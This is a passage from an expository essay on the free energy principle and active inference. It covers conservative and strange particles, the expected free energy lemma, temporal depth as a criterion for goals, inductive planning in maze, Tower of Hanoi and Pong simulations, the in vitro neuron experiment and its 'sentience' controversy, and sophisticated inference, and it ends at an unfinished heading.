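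Suppose a drop of oil drifts at 1 millimetre per second, and a random kick changes the distance it covers each second, with a standard deviation of 0.5 millimetres. Over three seconds, its most likely path, which is the path of least action, covers 1 millimetre each second. A path that covers 1.5, 1 and 0.5 millimetres ends in the same place but requires two kicks of one standard deviation each. These add 1 to its action, so it is $e^{-1}$, or 37%, as probable as the direct path. A system with smaller random kicks keeps more closely to its path of least action. If the standard deviation were 0.1 millimetres, the same detour would add 25 to the action and be about seventy billion times less probable than the direct path.

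Friston and colleagues simplify the mathematics by treating velocity, acceleration and higher rates of change as additional states. These quantities are the coefficients of a Taylor series, so a single point in the enlarged space describes a stretch of path. The method is exact when the flow is linear. Otherwise it is accurate only over a short time, which limits its use for describing long plans.

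### Assigning beliefs to what is inside

The next step divides the system into external states *η*, sensory states *s*, active states *a* and internal states *μ*. (In the formulas for the maze, *a* stood for a plan.) For the fish these are roughly the water and its contents, the receptors, the muscles and the brain. The division depends on which states influence which. The flow of the external and sensory states depends only on *η*, *s* and *a*, while the flow of the active and internal states depends only on *s*, *a* and *μ*. Each of the four kinds of state also has its own random fluctuations.

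The water never acts directly on the muscles or the brain, and the brain never acts directly on the water or the receptors. If the fluctuations are also independent of one another, the internal and external paths are independent given the blanket's path.

Each blanket path therefore has a most likely internal path and a probability distribution over external paths. Friston and colleagues pair the two. Suppose that a certain pattern of ripples along the fish's flank leads to certain neural activity, and that food lies ahead 90% of the time when the ripples have that pattern. The theorist then reads this neural activity as a 90% belief that food lies ahead. In symbols, $q_\mu(\eta) = p(\eta \mid s,a)$. The pairing works if different blanket paths lead to different internal paths; otherwise one internal path might have to stand for two beliefs. A condition for such a pairing is known for linear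 flows, but for nonlinear flows Friston and colleagues argue only that many systems should allow one.

Variational free energy exceeds surprisal only when the assigned belief differs from the exact one. Here the two beliefs are the same by definition, so free energy equals surprisal and the most likely internal path minimises it. Friston (2019) concedes that a similar step in the earlier monograph *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* could be seen as a mathematical "sleight of hand", because it makes free energy equal to surprisal by stipulation. The step is legitimate, but it only redescribes the motion of the fish's neurons in terms of belief and adds nothing to the Langevin equation's predictions about how they will behave.

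The second description is also too generous as it stands. Friston and colleagues point out in their shorter introduction to the free energy principle that the set-up is symmetrical, so one could swap the labels and say that the water's states encode beliefs about the fish.

### When a particle's own fluctuations vanish

Friston and colleagues break the symmetry by letting the fluctuations in the particle's sensory, active and internal states shrink to zero while the outside world stays noisy, which gives a conservative particle. The fish now always takes its path of least action, as the oil drop does when the kicks are very small, but the water around it does not.

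The justification is that random fluctuations tend to average out in large things, which is why a thrown ball follows a smooth curve although its molecules do not. In the shorter introduction, Friston and colleagues answer the objection that neurons are noisy by saying that the average activity of thousands of neurons is almost free of noise. They compare studying single neurons to studying single molecules to find out how a fluid flows. Da Costa makes the same assumption by describing the organism coarsely enough for classical mechanics to govern it, though not necessarily its environment. A real fish can only approximate this noise-free limit, so every result from here on is exact only for an idealised fish.

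Without noise, the sensory path fully determines the paths of the muscles and the brain. Friston and colleagues call active and internal states together autonomous states, *α*. The external path then adds no information about what the fish will do, and both the active and the internal states move in the direction that lowers variational free energy. Actions can lower it only by improving the accuracy of predictions, so the fish looks as if it is trying to make its sensations match its predictions.

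A thermostat does the same when it turns on the heating. The paper calls this kind of behaviour "control as inference" and compares it to homeostasis. The account so far does not involve the future.

### The lemma

The central result concerns the surprisal of a whole autonomous path, $-\ln p(\alpha)$. By the ordinary rules of probability, one can write it as an average over all the external and sensory paths that might accompany *α*:

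$$-\ln p(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln p(\eta,s) + \ln p(\eta \mid \alpha)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln p(\alpha \mid \eta,s) + \ln p(s \mid \eta,\alpha)\big].$$

This holds for any system. The second average compares two uncertainties: how unpredictable the particle's behaviour is to someone who knows the outside world and the particle's sensations, and how unpredictable its sensations are to someone who knows the outside world and the particle's behaviour. In a conservative particle both are at the same minimum, so they cancel. Since the sensory path already fixes the autonomous path, one can rearrange what remains as

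$$-\ln p(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{p(s \mid \alpha)}\big[-\ln p(s)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p(s \mid \alpha)}\big[D\big(p(\eta \mid s,\alpha) \,\|\, p(\eta \mid \alpha)\big)\big].$$

The right-hand side has the form of expected free energy, $G(\alpha)$, which is an expected cost minus an expected information gain. Friston and colleagues conclude that the most likely autonomous paths of a conservative particle look as if they maximise information gain while minimising cost.

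In a small discrete example of the identity, nutrients reach a cell from the upper left with probability 0.4, from the lower left with probability 0.4 and from the right with probability 0.2. Each source produces a different sensory history. The cell always turns left after either of the first two histories and right after the third, so a left turn has a probability of 0.8 and a surprisal of 0.223.

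The expected free energy of a turn is its expected cost minus the expected information gain. A cell that turns left has had one of two sensory histories, each with an overall probability of 0.4, so the expected cost is 0.916. Someone who knew only that the cell had turned left would give the two sources even odds, and learning the sensory history would tell them which source it was, an information gain of 0.693. The expected free energy of a left turn is therefore 0.916 − 0.693 = 0.223. For a right turn, the cost is 1.609 and the information gain is zero, so the expected free energy is 1.609, which equals the surprisal. The more probable turn has the lower expected free energy, as the lemma requires, although critics dispute whether the identity supports any talk of seeking.

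Each term means something slightly different here than it did in the maze. The rat's preferences were a table of numbers that a designer chose. The cell's "preferences" are the overall probabilities of its sensory histories, so by definition it prefers whatever it usually senses. Friston and colleagues acknowledge this, describing these probabilities as the ones that characterise the particle. The definition gives a sensible answer for a healthy fish, because healthy fish usually eat. But it also implies that a moth that reliably circles a lamp prefers to circle lamps. A biologist who thinks the moth has a different goal would need a different notion of preference.

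For a conservative particle, ambiguity is the same whatever the particle does, so Friston and colleagues call the ambiguity term redundant as a description of such particles. They keep it in applications so that simulated agents will seek out unambiguous situations.

The animal that chose the hopper over the jamming lever did so entirely because of ambiguity, so the lemma doesn't directly apply to it. A footnote suggests getting round this by treating sensory noise as a fast-changing part of the outside world. The jam then becomes a hidden cause that each press reveals, and the lever scores 0, the same as the hopper. Gottwald and Braun complained about this kind of relabelling.

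### From a bound to an equality

Friston's 2019 result was weaker. He worked with states instead of paths and assumed that the system settles into a steady state, a fixed distribution describing how often it visits each possible state in the long run. He proved that expected free energy is an upper bound on the surprisal of a future autonomous state, provided that the system has had time to converge, so that the best prediction of its state is the steady-state distribution. He first showed that expected free energy equals surprisal for the sensory, active and internal states taken together. He then averaged over the sensory states, which turns the equality into an inequality.

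An upper bound on surprisal is awkward as an account of behaviour because it may not rank options in the same order as surprisal does. Suppose one future state has a surprisal of 1 and an expected free energy of 3, while another has a surprisal of 2 and an expected free energy of 2.5. Expected free energy is above surprisal in both cases, but the state with the lower expected free energy is less likely. Friston accordingly wrote that the most likely course of behaviour *approximately* minimises expected free energy.

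The assumption of convergence also fits poorly with planning. Planning is mostly about how to reach one state from another, but the bound applies only after what Friston calls a critical time, when the system's initial state has effectively stopped affecting it. He did associate planning with particles that have long critical times, which pass through many more configurations before converging. Particles with short critical times show a simple, reflex-like self-organisation.

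The later papers consider paths instead of states, and assume an absence of noise instead of convergence. In the shorter introduction, Friston and colleagues write that expected free energy "is not a bound" and that it is the action of autonomous paths. Because the two quantities are equal, ranking paths by expected free energy puts them in the right order, and the path with the least is the most likely. The paper on path integrals also drops any assumption that a steady state exists, but the result now covers only conservative particles.

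*On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) uses the new version to define active inference as what a system does when its active states follow a path of stationary action. In their 2025 paper on reasoning, Friston and colleagues still give the path integral formulation as the source of the formula for expected free energy. A good deal of the literature therefore depends on this derivation for its claim that the formula comes from physics.

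### Actions that the inside does not register

So far the particle's beliefs have been about the outside world. To plan, it would also need beliefs about its own actions, which is the purpose of what Friston and colleagues call strange particles. A strange particle is a conservative particle whose active states do not directly influence its internal states. The fish's brain, for example, might find out what the tail is doing only by sensing the stretch of a muscle or the rush of water along the flank.

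If the inside registered each action directly, actions would be part of the evidence and there would be nothing to infer about them. When it does not, an action is one more hidden cause of what the fish senses, like a current. The belief that the theorist assigns to an internal path then has to cover both:

$$q_\mu(\eta, a) = p(\eta, a \mid s).$$

An inference about actions needs a prior probability for each action, and the lemma provides it. The surprisal of an autonomous path is its expected free energy, so before any sensory evidence comes in, the paths with low expected free energy are the probable ones. The internal path now minimises a generalised free energy,

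$$F_{\text{gen}} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[-\ln p(\eta, s \mid \alpha) + G(\alpha) + \ln q(\eta,a)\big].$$

This has the same form as variational free energy, but with actions added to the hidden causes and $G(\alpha)$ as the prior surprisal of those actions. Friston and colleagues write that a strange particle will look as if it believes it acts like a conservative particle, "because it is" one.

They describe this as a move from control as inference to planning as inference. Under control, a system infers the state of the world and corrects any mismatch. Under planning, it also infers what it will do, using a prior that favours informative and preferred courses of action. They compare this to the move from homeostasis, which corrects a disturbance after it happens, to allostasis, in which the body adjusts in advance.

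According to the paper, only the internal paths minimise the generalised free energy. For the active states "nothing has changed", since they still move in a way that lowers variational free energy, as the thermostat's do. An observer, however, sees behaviour that appears to seek information and preferred outcomes.

This falls short of planning as comparison, which requires a system to represent options that it goes on to reject. In a conservative particle, the sensory path fixes the active path, so the exact belief about action given that sensory path is certain, and no rejected option has any probability. Alternatives can appear only where some of the sensory path is still unknown, which in practice means the future. Friston and colleagues treat future sensations as random variables for a strange particle, but they are "deliberately vague" about how far into the future the description extends.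 They say some particles may have a horizon so short that their behaviour is largely reflex, as when a bacterium swims up a chemical gradient, while others may have a longer horizon and show curiosity.

### The fish that expects to be fed

Friston and colleagues admit that the picture is counterintuitive and explain it with their example of the fish that seems to search for food but believes that the water delivers it. The fish predicts the sensations of being carried towards food, and its muscles move to make those predictions come true. It is unaware that it is the agent and, they write, "just believes this is how the world works".

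The example seems to conflict with the paper's other claim, that strange particles have beliefs about their own actions and even a sense of self. The two are compatible if believing something about a movement differs from believing that one made it. The fish has beliefs about what its tail is doing, but it treats the tail as one more cause of sensation, like the current. Friston and colleagues add that a fish could become aware of its control by learning which of its neural events go with which sensory consequences. They say that only particles with deeper models, including beliefs about how uncertain their other beliefs are, can recognize themselves as the authors of their actions.

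The example also separates having a goal from having some grasp of an action as a means to that goal. People normally attribute the two together, as when we say that a rat goes to the cue in order to find the food. The fish expects food, and its movements fulfil that expectation, but it has no belief that the movements are a means to getting food.

### Handwriting and looking at a face

Friston and colleagues illustrate the theory with two simulations from earlier work. In the first, an artificial arm makes movements that look like handwriting. Its internal model contains six variables that rise and fall in turn, following equations first used for predators and prey. Each variable corresponds to a location that attracts the finger. The internal states predict the sensations that this attraction would produce, and the active states apply forces to the joints until the sensory input matches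 the prediction. The finger traces what looks like a series of the letters *j* and *a*. The simulation never calculates expected free energy, because the researchers wrote the pattern of movement directly into the model as a prior. Like the fish, the agent attributes its movements to causes outside itself.

The second simulation does calculate expected free energy. An agent looks at a picture of an upright face but can see only a small part at a time. Its three hypotheses are that the face is upright, upside down or rotated. The agent updates its beliefs in sixteen steps of 12 milliseconds and then moves its eye to another place, eight times in all. Before each movement, it scores each place it could look next by its expected free energy. The researchers gave the agent no preferences, so the scores depend only on how much it expects to learn from each place about which hypothesis is true.

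Its eye goes to informative parts of the face, and its confidence in the right hypothesis grows with successive looks. It also avoids returning to the place it has just left, since there is little more to learn there. People do the same, and psychologists call it inhibition of return. In the 2019 monograph, Friston says that the rule used for the handwriting, which only ever lowers present free energy, could not have produced these eye movements.

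The eye-movement agent plans in the sense of comparison, at least one step ahead, because it represents many places to look and scores them before it moves. But like the maze agent, it does so because researchers programmed it to compute the scores. Friston describes this as reversing the original aim, which was to start with a system's dynamics and work out what it appears to prefer. Here the modeller starts with preferences and derives the dynamics.

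The original simulation dates from 2012, a decade before the lemma. It is good evidence that minimising expected free energy is enough to produce lifelike patterns of looking, but it would be equally good evidence if the lemma were false. Evidence for the lemma would have to come from a system that nobody had programmed to minimise expected free energy, with measurements showing that its most likely paths are those with the lowest expected free energy.

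### What an observer is entitled to say

Friston and colleagues ask whether minimising free energy explains what happens inside a particle or only describes it. They answer that, because the blanket hides the internal states, one can say only that "it *looks as if*" the inside infers the outside. For the same reason, they exclude inert particles, which have no active states, from any claim about minds. Nothing that happens inside such a particle can affect what an observer could see, and they give the interior of a black hole as an example. They think this exclusion protects against panpsychism, the view that everything has some kind of mind.

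A researcher could test some of the assumptions by comparing statistical models of recordings from a particle and its surroundings, to find out whether the fluctuations are smooth and whether the states influence one another in the required pattern. Friston and colleagues cite a worked example that uses brain imaging to look for nested Markov blankets, though they leave open how useful such methods will be. A successful test would show that the description applies to a particular animal, but not that the animal compares plans, because the lemma holds for any conservative particle, whatever mechanism produces its behaviour.

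The same group has sometimes claimed more. In the shorter introduction, Friston and colleagues show that the most likely internal paths of a particle without active states match the steps of a Bayesian filter, a standard engineering method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy data. They write that this takes the theory "beyond 'as if' arguments". The link is closer than a shared minimum because it concerns how the internal states change from moment to moment. But a filter estimates what is happening and does not choose actions, so the stronger claim is about perception. When they turn to planning, they again write that conservative particles "appear to plan".

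The strongest statement is in Friston's 2019 monograph. He accepts that for most systems, talk of selecting actions is "simply a description". He makes an exception for a system whose generative model covers future paths and includes the prior belief that its actions minimise expected free energy. He writes that the "as if" no longer applies to such a system, and that its beliefs effectively cause its active states.

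## The view that planning is a matter of how far ahead a system's model reaches

The account of conservative particles gives apparent purpose to a thermostat as well as to a fish. Several writers who accept the free energy principle have therefore added a condition that only some free-energy-minimising systems meet. They hold that a system has goals if its generative model reaches into the future. Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, proposed an early version of this as an account of cognition. They thought that not every flexible response to the environment should count as cognition, because bacteria would then qualify. On their view, to have cognition an organism must be able to detach itself from the present and consider situations that do not exist.

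### Tea, natural selection and milk

Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, use a similar condition, temporal depth, as a test for having goals. Temporal depth is how far into the future a generative model represents the consequences of possible actions. Some systems lower only their present variational free energy, while others can also lower expected free energy because they model what would follow from actions they have not taken. A goal is then a future state the model represents, which may never come about. By this test, they write, "you and I can have 'goals', but the weather cannot".

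A cup of tea cooling in a cold room is at the bottom of Beni and Friston's scale. They allow that its approach to room temperature is goal-directed in an austere sense, as the cybernetics pioneer Norbert Wiener would have. But the rate of cooling depends only on the present difference in temperature, and a physicist can predict it without supposing that the cup expects anything. A person who adds cold milk to the tea is at the top of the scale. She wants to avoid the surprise of a scalded tongue, and she could find out how hot the tea is by taking a careful sip. She can compare adding milk, taking a sip and taking a large gulp, even though she will never take the gulp.

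Evolution is a harder case because its products look designed, and several theorists have described natural selection as minimising free energy. Beni and Friston grant that one could go further and describe selection as if it expected certain gene variants to do well, but they reject that description because evolution lacks temporal depth. They quote an earlier paper by Friston, according to which natural selection acts in the present on competing organisms that exist, while a planner selects among courses of action that are still only possible. They also deny that a single cell has advanced agency. A cell may have several levels of organisation, but they think its model does not cover the outcomes of future actions.

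The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr held in 1961 that an individual can act purposefully if it has been "programmed", as a migrating bird has, but that a historical process such as evolution cannot. He later separated five uses of the word "teleology", ranging from the cooling of a hot object to the deliberate tactics of lionesses that split into two groups to trap their prey. Beni and Friston keep his distinction between individuals and historical processes but require a model of consequences instead of a program. Their criterion is probably stricter, since an insect that selects its host plant by a fixed rule acts purposefully for Mayr but does not need a model of what would happen on other plants.

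The biologist Michael Levin, by contrast, finds goals at every scale of life, including in groups of cells that coordinate by electrical signals to build an organ. Beni and Friston accept that all these systems minimise free energy, but object that Levin's account has only one kind of goal-directedness and so cannot distinguish cells forming an organ from a person making tea.

It is less clear which physical fact determines the side of the line a system falls on. Beni and Friston identify agents with strange particles, whose active states do not directly influence their internal states. That condition concerns wiring and does not mention the future. A simple thermostat appears to meet it, since switching on the heater affects the sensing element only by warming the room. It is also not enough that a system's likely paths minimise expected free energy, because Beni and Friston say this of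 conservative particles in general. They say an agent differs in that its generative model explicitly includes this minimisation. So the content of the model has to distinguish a person from a thermostat.

They also distinguish Markovian processes, whose next state depends only on the present one, from agents, which they call non-Markovian because possible futures affect their actions. This is hard to accept literally because, as they say themselves, an agent's actions are caused by its present beliefs about the future, not by future events. Those beliefs are part of the agent's present state, and once we include them, the present state predicts the next one as well as it does for the tea.

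### Reactive, sentient and intentional

In *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023) divide behaviour into three kinds. Reactive behaviour responds to the present situation and anticipates nothing. A thermostat is reactive, and so is a program that looks up its current state in a table and takes the action with the highest stored value. Sentient behaviour depends on the predicted sensory consequences of actions. Intentional behaviour also aims at a particular end state, which may be many steps away.

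"Sentient" is a technical term here and does not imply that the system feels anything. The standard active-inference agent is sentient by definition, because it scores its options by expected free energy. If *u* is an option, the rules for the second and third kinds of behaviour are

$$P_{\text{sentient}}(u) \propto e^{-G(u)}, \qquad P_{\text{intentional}}(u) \propto e^{-G(u)-H(u)},$$

where *H* is a penalty for options that lead away from the intended state. Friston and colleagues suggest that insects might be sentient and mammals intentional. They add that a baby could not act intentionally, because it does not yet have a precise model of the hidden states of its world.

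The two papers therefore differ on what a system needs in order to have goals. For Beni and Friston, a system has goals in the advanced sense if it models the consequences of its actions, so any animal that can anticipate those consequences has them. In the threefold scheme, the same animal might be merely sentient, because its preferences concern what it will observe, whereas an intention concerns the hidden state of the world.

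### Working backwards from the end

Friston and colleagues compute the penalty *H* with a method they call inductive planning. It resembles the backward induction that makes a recursive agent optimal, but it determines only which states are reachable, not how good they are.

Take a rat in the third of six rooms in a row, with food in the sixth. At each step it can move to a neighbouring room or stay where it is. The designer first fixes the intended state, room 6, and writes $I_0$ for the set that contains only this state. The agent then works backwards. It forms $I_{n+1}$ from all the states in which some action could lead to a state in $I_n$, counting a transition as possible if its probability exceeds a small threshold *ε*. This gives

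$$I_0=\{6\},\quad I_1=\{5,6\},\quad I_2=\{4,5,6\},\quad I_3=\{3,4,5,6\}.$$

The agent stops when the set includes its present state. Here that takes three steps, so the food is three moves away, and after the next move the rat must be somewhere in $I_2$. If *n* is the number of steps back and $q(x' \mid u)$ is the agent's belief about where option *u* will take it, the penalty is

$$H(u) = c \sum_{x' \notin I_{n-1}} q(x' \mid u),$$

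with *c* a large number. Only a move to room 4 escapes it. If *c* is 6.9 nats, the rat becomes a thousand times less likely to stay put or turn back than it would be to go forward, other things being equal. It then moves, and repeats the calculation from its new position.

Within these limits the agent still minimises expected free energy, so it can satisfy its curiosity when doing so doesn't reduce its progress. The hungry rat gave up food to read a useless panel for the 1.61 nats of information it offered, and a penalty of 6.9 would have made the rat choose the food.

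This is closer to planning as commitment than anything the standard maze agent does. The end is settled in advance, the agent has to find means to it, and the end rules out some options before the agent compares the rest. These are the main roles that Bratman and colleagues gave to plans. In these simulations, however, the researchers choose the intended state, and the agent has no procedure for adopting an intention or for dropping one that is no longer worth pursuing.

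Friston and colleagues say that the method suits only agents with precise goals and precise beliefs about which transitions are possible. The threshold *ε* adds another risk because it treats likely and barely possible transitions alike. If a bridge holds one time in twenty and *ε* is one in a hundred, the method counts the bridge as open. If the bridge is also on the shortest route, the method penalizes the agent for taking the longer, safe route.

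### A maze and a puzzle

Friston and colleagues tried the method on a maze in which the agent could see only whether its own square was white or black. Black squares were mildly unpleasant. The agent began without knowing which squares were which, and for 256 steps its only strong motive was to learn. It covered the maze efficiently and did not return to familiar squares until it had visited every one. The researchers then gave it the intention of reaching a target location. With a weak preference for white squares, of about 2.7 to 1, it took a short cut across a black one. With a preference of about 55 to 1, it followed a white path of some 20 steps to the target. Its preferences changed which transitions it treated as possible, and so constrained how it reached the target.

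The second task was a version of the Tower of Hanoi. Four coloured balls sit on three pillars, in any of 360 arrangements, and the agent has to turn one arrangement into another by moving one ball at a time. Two agents attempted the same 100 problems, with 12 moves allowed for each, and both calculated expected free energy only one move ahead. The first agent preferred views that resembled the target. It solved the problems that needed four moves or fewer and failed the rest. The second agent had the target as an intended state, worked backwards from it, up to 64 moves deep, and solved all 100 problems.

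However, the second agent had both a goal defined over hidden states and a far longer horizon, so the comparison does not separate their effects. In this puzzle, seeing the balls reveals the whole arrangement, so the distinction between hidden states and observations can hardly matter. An agent with a goal defined over observations could presumably solve the eight-move problems too if it searched eight moves ahead. The result is good evidence for the undisputed claim that a long horizon helps, but weak evidence that intentions have to concern hidden states.

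It also complicates the idea of depth, because how far ahead an agent searches is different from how distant a goal it can reach. In one sense, both agents looked one move ahead. Yet the first could complete four moves because resemblance to the target happened to guide it, and the second could complete eight because a separate calculation had already ruled out the wrong moves.

### Neurons in a dish

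The third simulation, of the video game Pong, was meant to explain an experiment on living cells. For *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) grew cortical neurons from mouse embryos or human stem cells on a chip covered with electrodes. Eight electrodes delivered pulses whose position and rate indicated where the ball was. The researchers measured activity in other regions and used it to move the paddle up or down. When the paddle hit the ball, the cells received a brief, regular pulse. When it missed, they received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball restarted in a random direction.

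This design came from the free energy principle. Nobody knows what a dish of neurons finds rewarding, but if it minimises free energy, it should come to avoid whatever leads to unpredictable input.

Kagan and colleagues analysed 399 sessions, of which 239 were games played by cultures that received the ball's position. The controls were chips without cells, cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the game, and a program that moved the paddle at random. They compared the first five minutes of play with the following fifteen. Only the cultures that received the ball's position improved, producing longer rallies and missing fewer serves. The human cells played worse than the empty chips and the random program in the first period but better in the second.

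A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied what followed a miss. Some cultures received the unpredictable stimulation, some had a period of silence before the ball restarted, and some received no feedback, so the ball bounced on. Only the first group improved significantly over a session. The silent group still did better than the group without feedback later in play, which fits the theory, since a random restart is also unpredictable.

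Other findings fit less well. The researchers measured the entropy of the cells' own activity as a stand-in for surprise. This entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after unpredictable stimulation, as they had predicted. But it rose further after silence, which produced no significant learning. The cultures also seemed to start afresh in each session. Kagan and colleagues call these results supportive but "not conclusive".

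In the simulation by Friston and colleagues, a ball bounced around a five-by-six grid, and a miss sent random input to all 30 of the agent's sensory channels. The agent had to learn what its hidden states looked like, and it had no preference for hitting the ball. Over 512 steps, or about two minutes of simulated time, it learned that some states led to unpredictable input. It began to avoid those states because their ambiguity gave them a high expected free energy. It hit nothing until step 150 and then produced rallies of up to seven hits.

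On a wider, lower grid, eight by four, the ball travelled further sideways and came back sooner. The agent took about twice as long to learn, and its best rallies fell to four. When the researchers made hitting the ball an intended state, rallies of four to six appeared after about a minute, and by three minutes the agent played fluently. Real cultures never played like that, so Friston and colleagues suggest one might call them sentient but not intentional.

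Neither half of that verdict is secure. A culture might play badly for many reasons besides a lack of intentions, including the coarse signals it receives. Short rallies also do not establish that the cells predict the consequences of their activity. Kagan and colleagues suggest that cells might minimise free energy through a mechanism in which regular stimulation stabilises the connections that were just active and irregular stimulation disrupts them. But a circuit that changed in this way could improve at Pong without any model of what its actions would bring about, and its behaviour would be reactive by the 2023 definitions. Friston and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning cannot explain the cultures' behaviour because nobody can reward them, but this mechanism needs no reward signal. They also did not simulate a reactive agent for comparison. Their simulated agent began with precise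 beliefs about the order of its 40 hidden states, and it is unclear what in a fresh culture would correspond to those beliefs.

### The quarrel over "sentience"

The title of the 2022 paper drew more objections than its data. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, a letter with thirty signatories, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) objected to the claim that a single layer of neurons had displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior", and defended scientists' negative reaction as legitimate. When the experiment appeared, the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones told the Science Media Centre that she found it "super cool" but that these were simple circuit responses. A post on the blog The NESS (2022) questioned even the word "playing", arguing that one could display the same inputs and outputs in hundreds of ways other than as a game of Pong.

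Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had meant the word in a deflationary sense, as a technical term like "surprise" and "belief" in their field. They had defined it in their paper as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They conceded that they had left out earlier work the critics identified, and proposed that papers of this kind include glossaries.

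A glossary would help, but the group's use of "sentience" has changed. A reactive learner meets its 2022 definition, which requires responsiveness and adaptation, but not its 2023 definition, which requires a model of the consequences of action. The experiment supports sentience fairly well under the 2022 definition and leaves the question open under the 2023 one. Neither definition matches the ordinary meaning, in which a sentient creature feels something. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* avoids the term because it invites this confusion.

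### Whether depth escapes the "as if"

We can read an engineered agent's temporal depth from its code. The maze agent considers two moves, and the quiz scheduler considers one question. For a fish or a dish of neurons, however, a theorist supplies the generative model. If we can say only that the fish looks as if it has a model, we can say only that it looks as if its model has depth. Corcoran and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a system we can describe as minimising free energy need not carry out any such computation. Beni and Friston write that sophisticated systems "look as if they" evaluate the consequences of their choices, and warn against taking the features of such models as literal features of the system.

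Their treatment of evolution shows the difficulty. They admit that natural selection can be described as foresighted, but reject that description because evolution has no temporal depth. Yet if temporal depth is a property of the description, the foresighted description has it. To exclude evolution, they need a fact about the process itself. They quote a passage from Friston that supplies one, namely that selection sorts organisms that exist, while a planner sorts options that do not. This is a good reason, but it amounts to treating planning as comparison, and it requires evidence that something inside the system represents the rejected options.

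The physics does not determine how far ahead a system's model reaches, because the time horizon in the derivation for strange particles is deliberately vague. The derivation does not, for example, assign a horizon of two seconds to a bacterium and two days to a person.

A defender can reply that a quantity may be useful without having a sharp threshold. Beni and Friston say they want a measure of different kinds of agency rather than fixed categories, and use "genuine" agency only for want of a better word. They do not calculate the depth of any actual system, but the simulations suggest how a researcher might start. A wider Pong grid requires more anticipation, and the simulated agent's best rally falls from seven hits to four when the grid is widened. A researcher could make a task steadily harder for two animals and note where each begins to fail, or fit models with different horizons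 to the same behaviour and see which predicts it best.

Such comparisons could be objective in the limited sense that two researchers who agreed on the family of models and on what the animals prefer should reach the same ranking. This agreement matters because an agent in the Tower of Hanoi solved four-move problems while looking only one move ahead, by choosing moves that made the position more like the target. An observer who did not know this might have credited it with a horizon of four. A measured depth is therefore relative to a stated set of assumptions. It can rank a rat above a thermostat, but it does not establish whether the rat represents the futures described in the model.

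## The view that planning is a computation carried out inside the agent

A programmed agent, unlike a fish or a dish of neurons, contains its own model of the future. Its forecasts, preferences and scores are numbers in a computer's memory, and anyone with access can read or change them. This supports the view that such an agent literally plans, because it represents several possible futures and compares them, and the comparison causes its next action.

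The causal condition separates the maze agent from the fish. The surprisal of a fish's path might equal its expected free energy even if nothing in the fish calculates either quantity. The maze agent calculates a score for each option before it moves, and its move depends on those scores. If an engineer overwrites the score for turning right with a lower one, the agent becomes more likely to turn right.

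### One decision cycle

*Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) defines an agent by its parts, which include a preferred distribution over states or observations, a set of candidate plans, a rule for choosing actions and a generative model. In a simple simulation, the model consists mostly of two tables. Table A gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state, and table B gives the probability of moving from one state to another under each action. A separate table, C, gives the agent's preferences.

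A cycle begins when the agent receives an observation and uses table A to update its beliefs. At the junction of the T-maze, this leaves the rat with even odds on the two arms. It then lists its options, which for a rat looking one move ahead are the left arm, the right arm and the cue. For each option, it uses table B to predict the resulting state and table A to predict what it would observe there. Table C gives the penalty for each predicted observation. Subtracting the expected information gain from the expected penalty gives the scores worked out earlier, 1.561 for the cue and 1.886 for either arm.

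The agent converts these scores into probabilities proportional to $e^{-G(a)}$, which gives the cue 41% and each arm just under 30%. It then samples an action from these probabilities or, in many simulations, takes the most probable one. If it goes to the cue and learns that the food is on the left, the left arm scores 0.654 in the next cycle and the right arm 3.854. With only those two options, it goes left with a probability of 96%. Its memory also holds a forecast for the right arm, which it will probably reject, including a 90% chance of a shock.

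A shorter method seems possible. The agent could treat the preferred outcome as if it had already happened and use Bayes' rule to infer the action that led to it. Gottwald and Braun point out that if an agent has several preferred outcomes, this method picks a goal by how desirable it is and ignores whether the agent can reach it. A rat that preferred cheese to grain would usually aim for cheese even where cheese was nearly out of reach. Scoring the forecasts avoids this mistake.

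### Predicting one's own future beliefs

Recursive scoring adds a prediction of what the agent would believe after acting. *Sophisticated Inference* takes its name for this method from economics, where a sophisticated player has beliefs about other people's beliefs. Here the agent has beliefs about its own later ones. If *b* is its present belief and *b′* the belief it would hold after action *a* and outcome *o*, the score is

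$$G(b,a) = G_1(b,a) + \sum_o q(o \mid b,a) \sum_{a'} q(a' \mid b')\, G(b',a').$$

$G_1$ is the score for the next move alone. For each possible outcome, the agent works out what it would then believe, scores the actions it could take from there, and weights each score by the probability that it would take that action.

In the maze, visiting the cue now scores 2.34. The visit itself accounts for 1.56, and the other 0.78 comes from a second move that the rat expects to get right 96% of the time. The earlier figure of 2.21 assumed that the rat would always get this move right. Going straight to an arm scores 3.99. The probability of visiting the cue rises from 41% to 72% because the rat now takes into account what it will do with the information.

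The number of possible futures grows very quickly. On a grid of 64 squares with five actions, four moves allow about ten billion combinations of actions and states. The program drops any branch on which an action or outcome has a probability below 1/16. It typically evaluates a few hundred paths, which takes a fraction of a second on a personal computer.

*Sophisticated Inference* compares a rat that plans this way over two moves with one that looks only one move ahead. Both rats visited the cue at first, but because the food was almost always on the left, they eventually learned to go straight there. The short-sighted rat learned this in fewer trials. When the cue was mildly unpleasant, however, the short-sighted rat stayed in the centre and learned nothing, while the other still went to the cue. The rats differ both in how far ahead they look and in whether they predict their own beliefs.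 But a longer horizon alone would probably not have helped the short-sighted rat, because an agent that scores fixed two-move plans will tolerate an unpleasantness of only 0.33 to see the cue, and here the unpleasantness was 1.

In a larger maze, some squares delivered mild shocks and the rat preferred to be near the centre. With a planning horizon of three moves or fewer, it stopped at a barrier of unpleasant squares, because every short excursion looked worse than staying put. With a horizon of four, it first moved away from the centre, then reached it by the shortest path. The researchers changed only the number of moves the program represented, so we can be confident that representing later moves caused the detour.

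### Planning in a model the agent has learned

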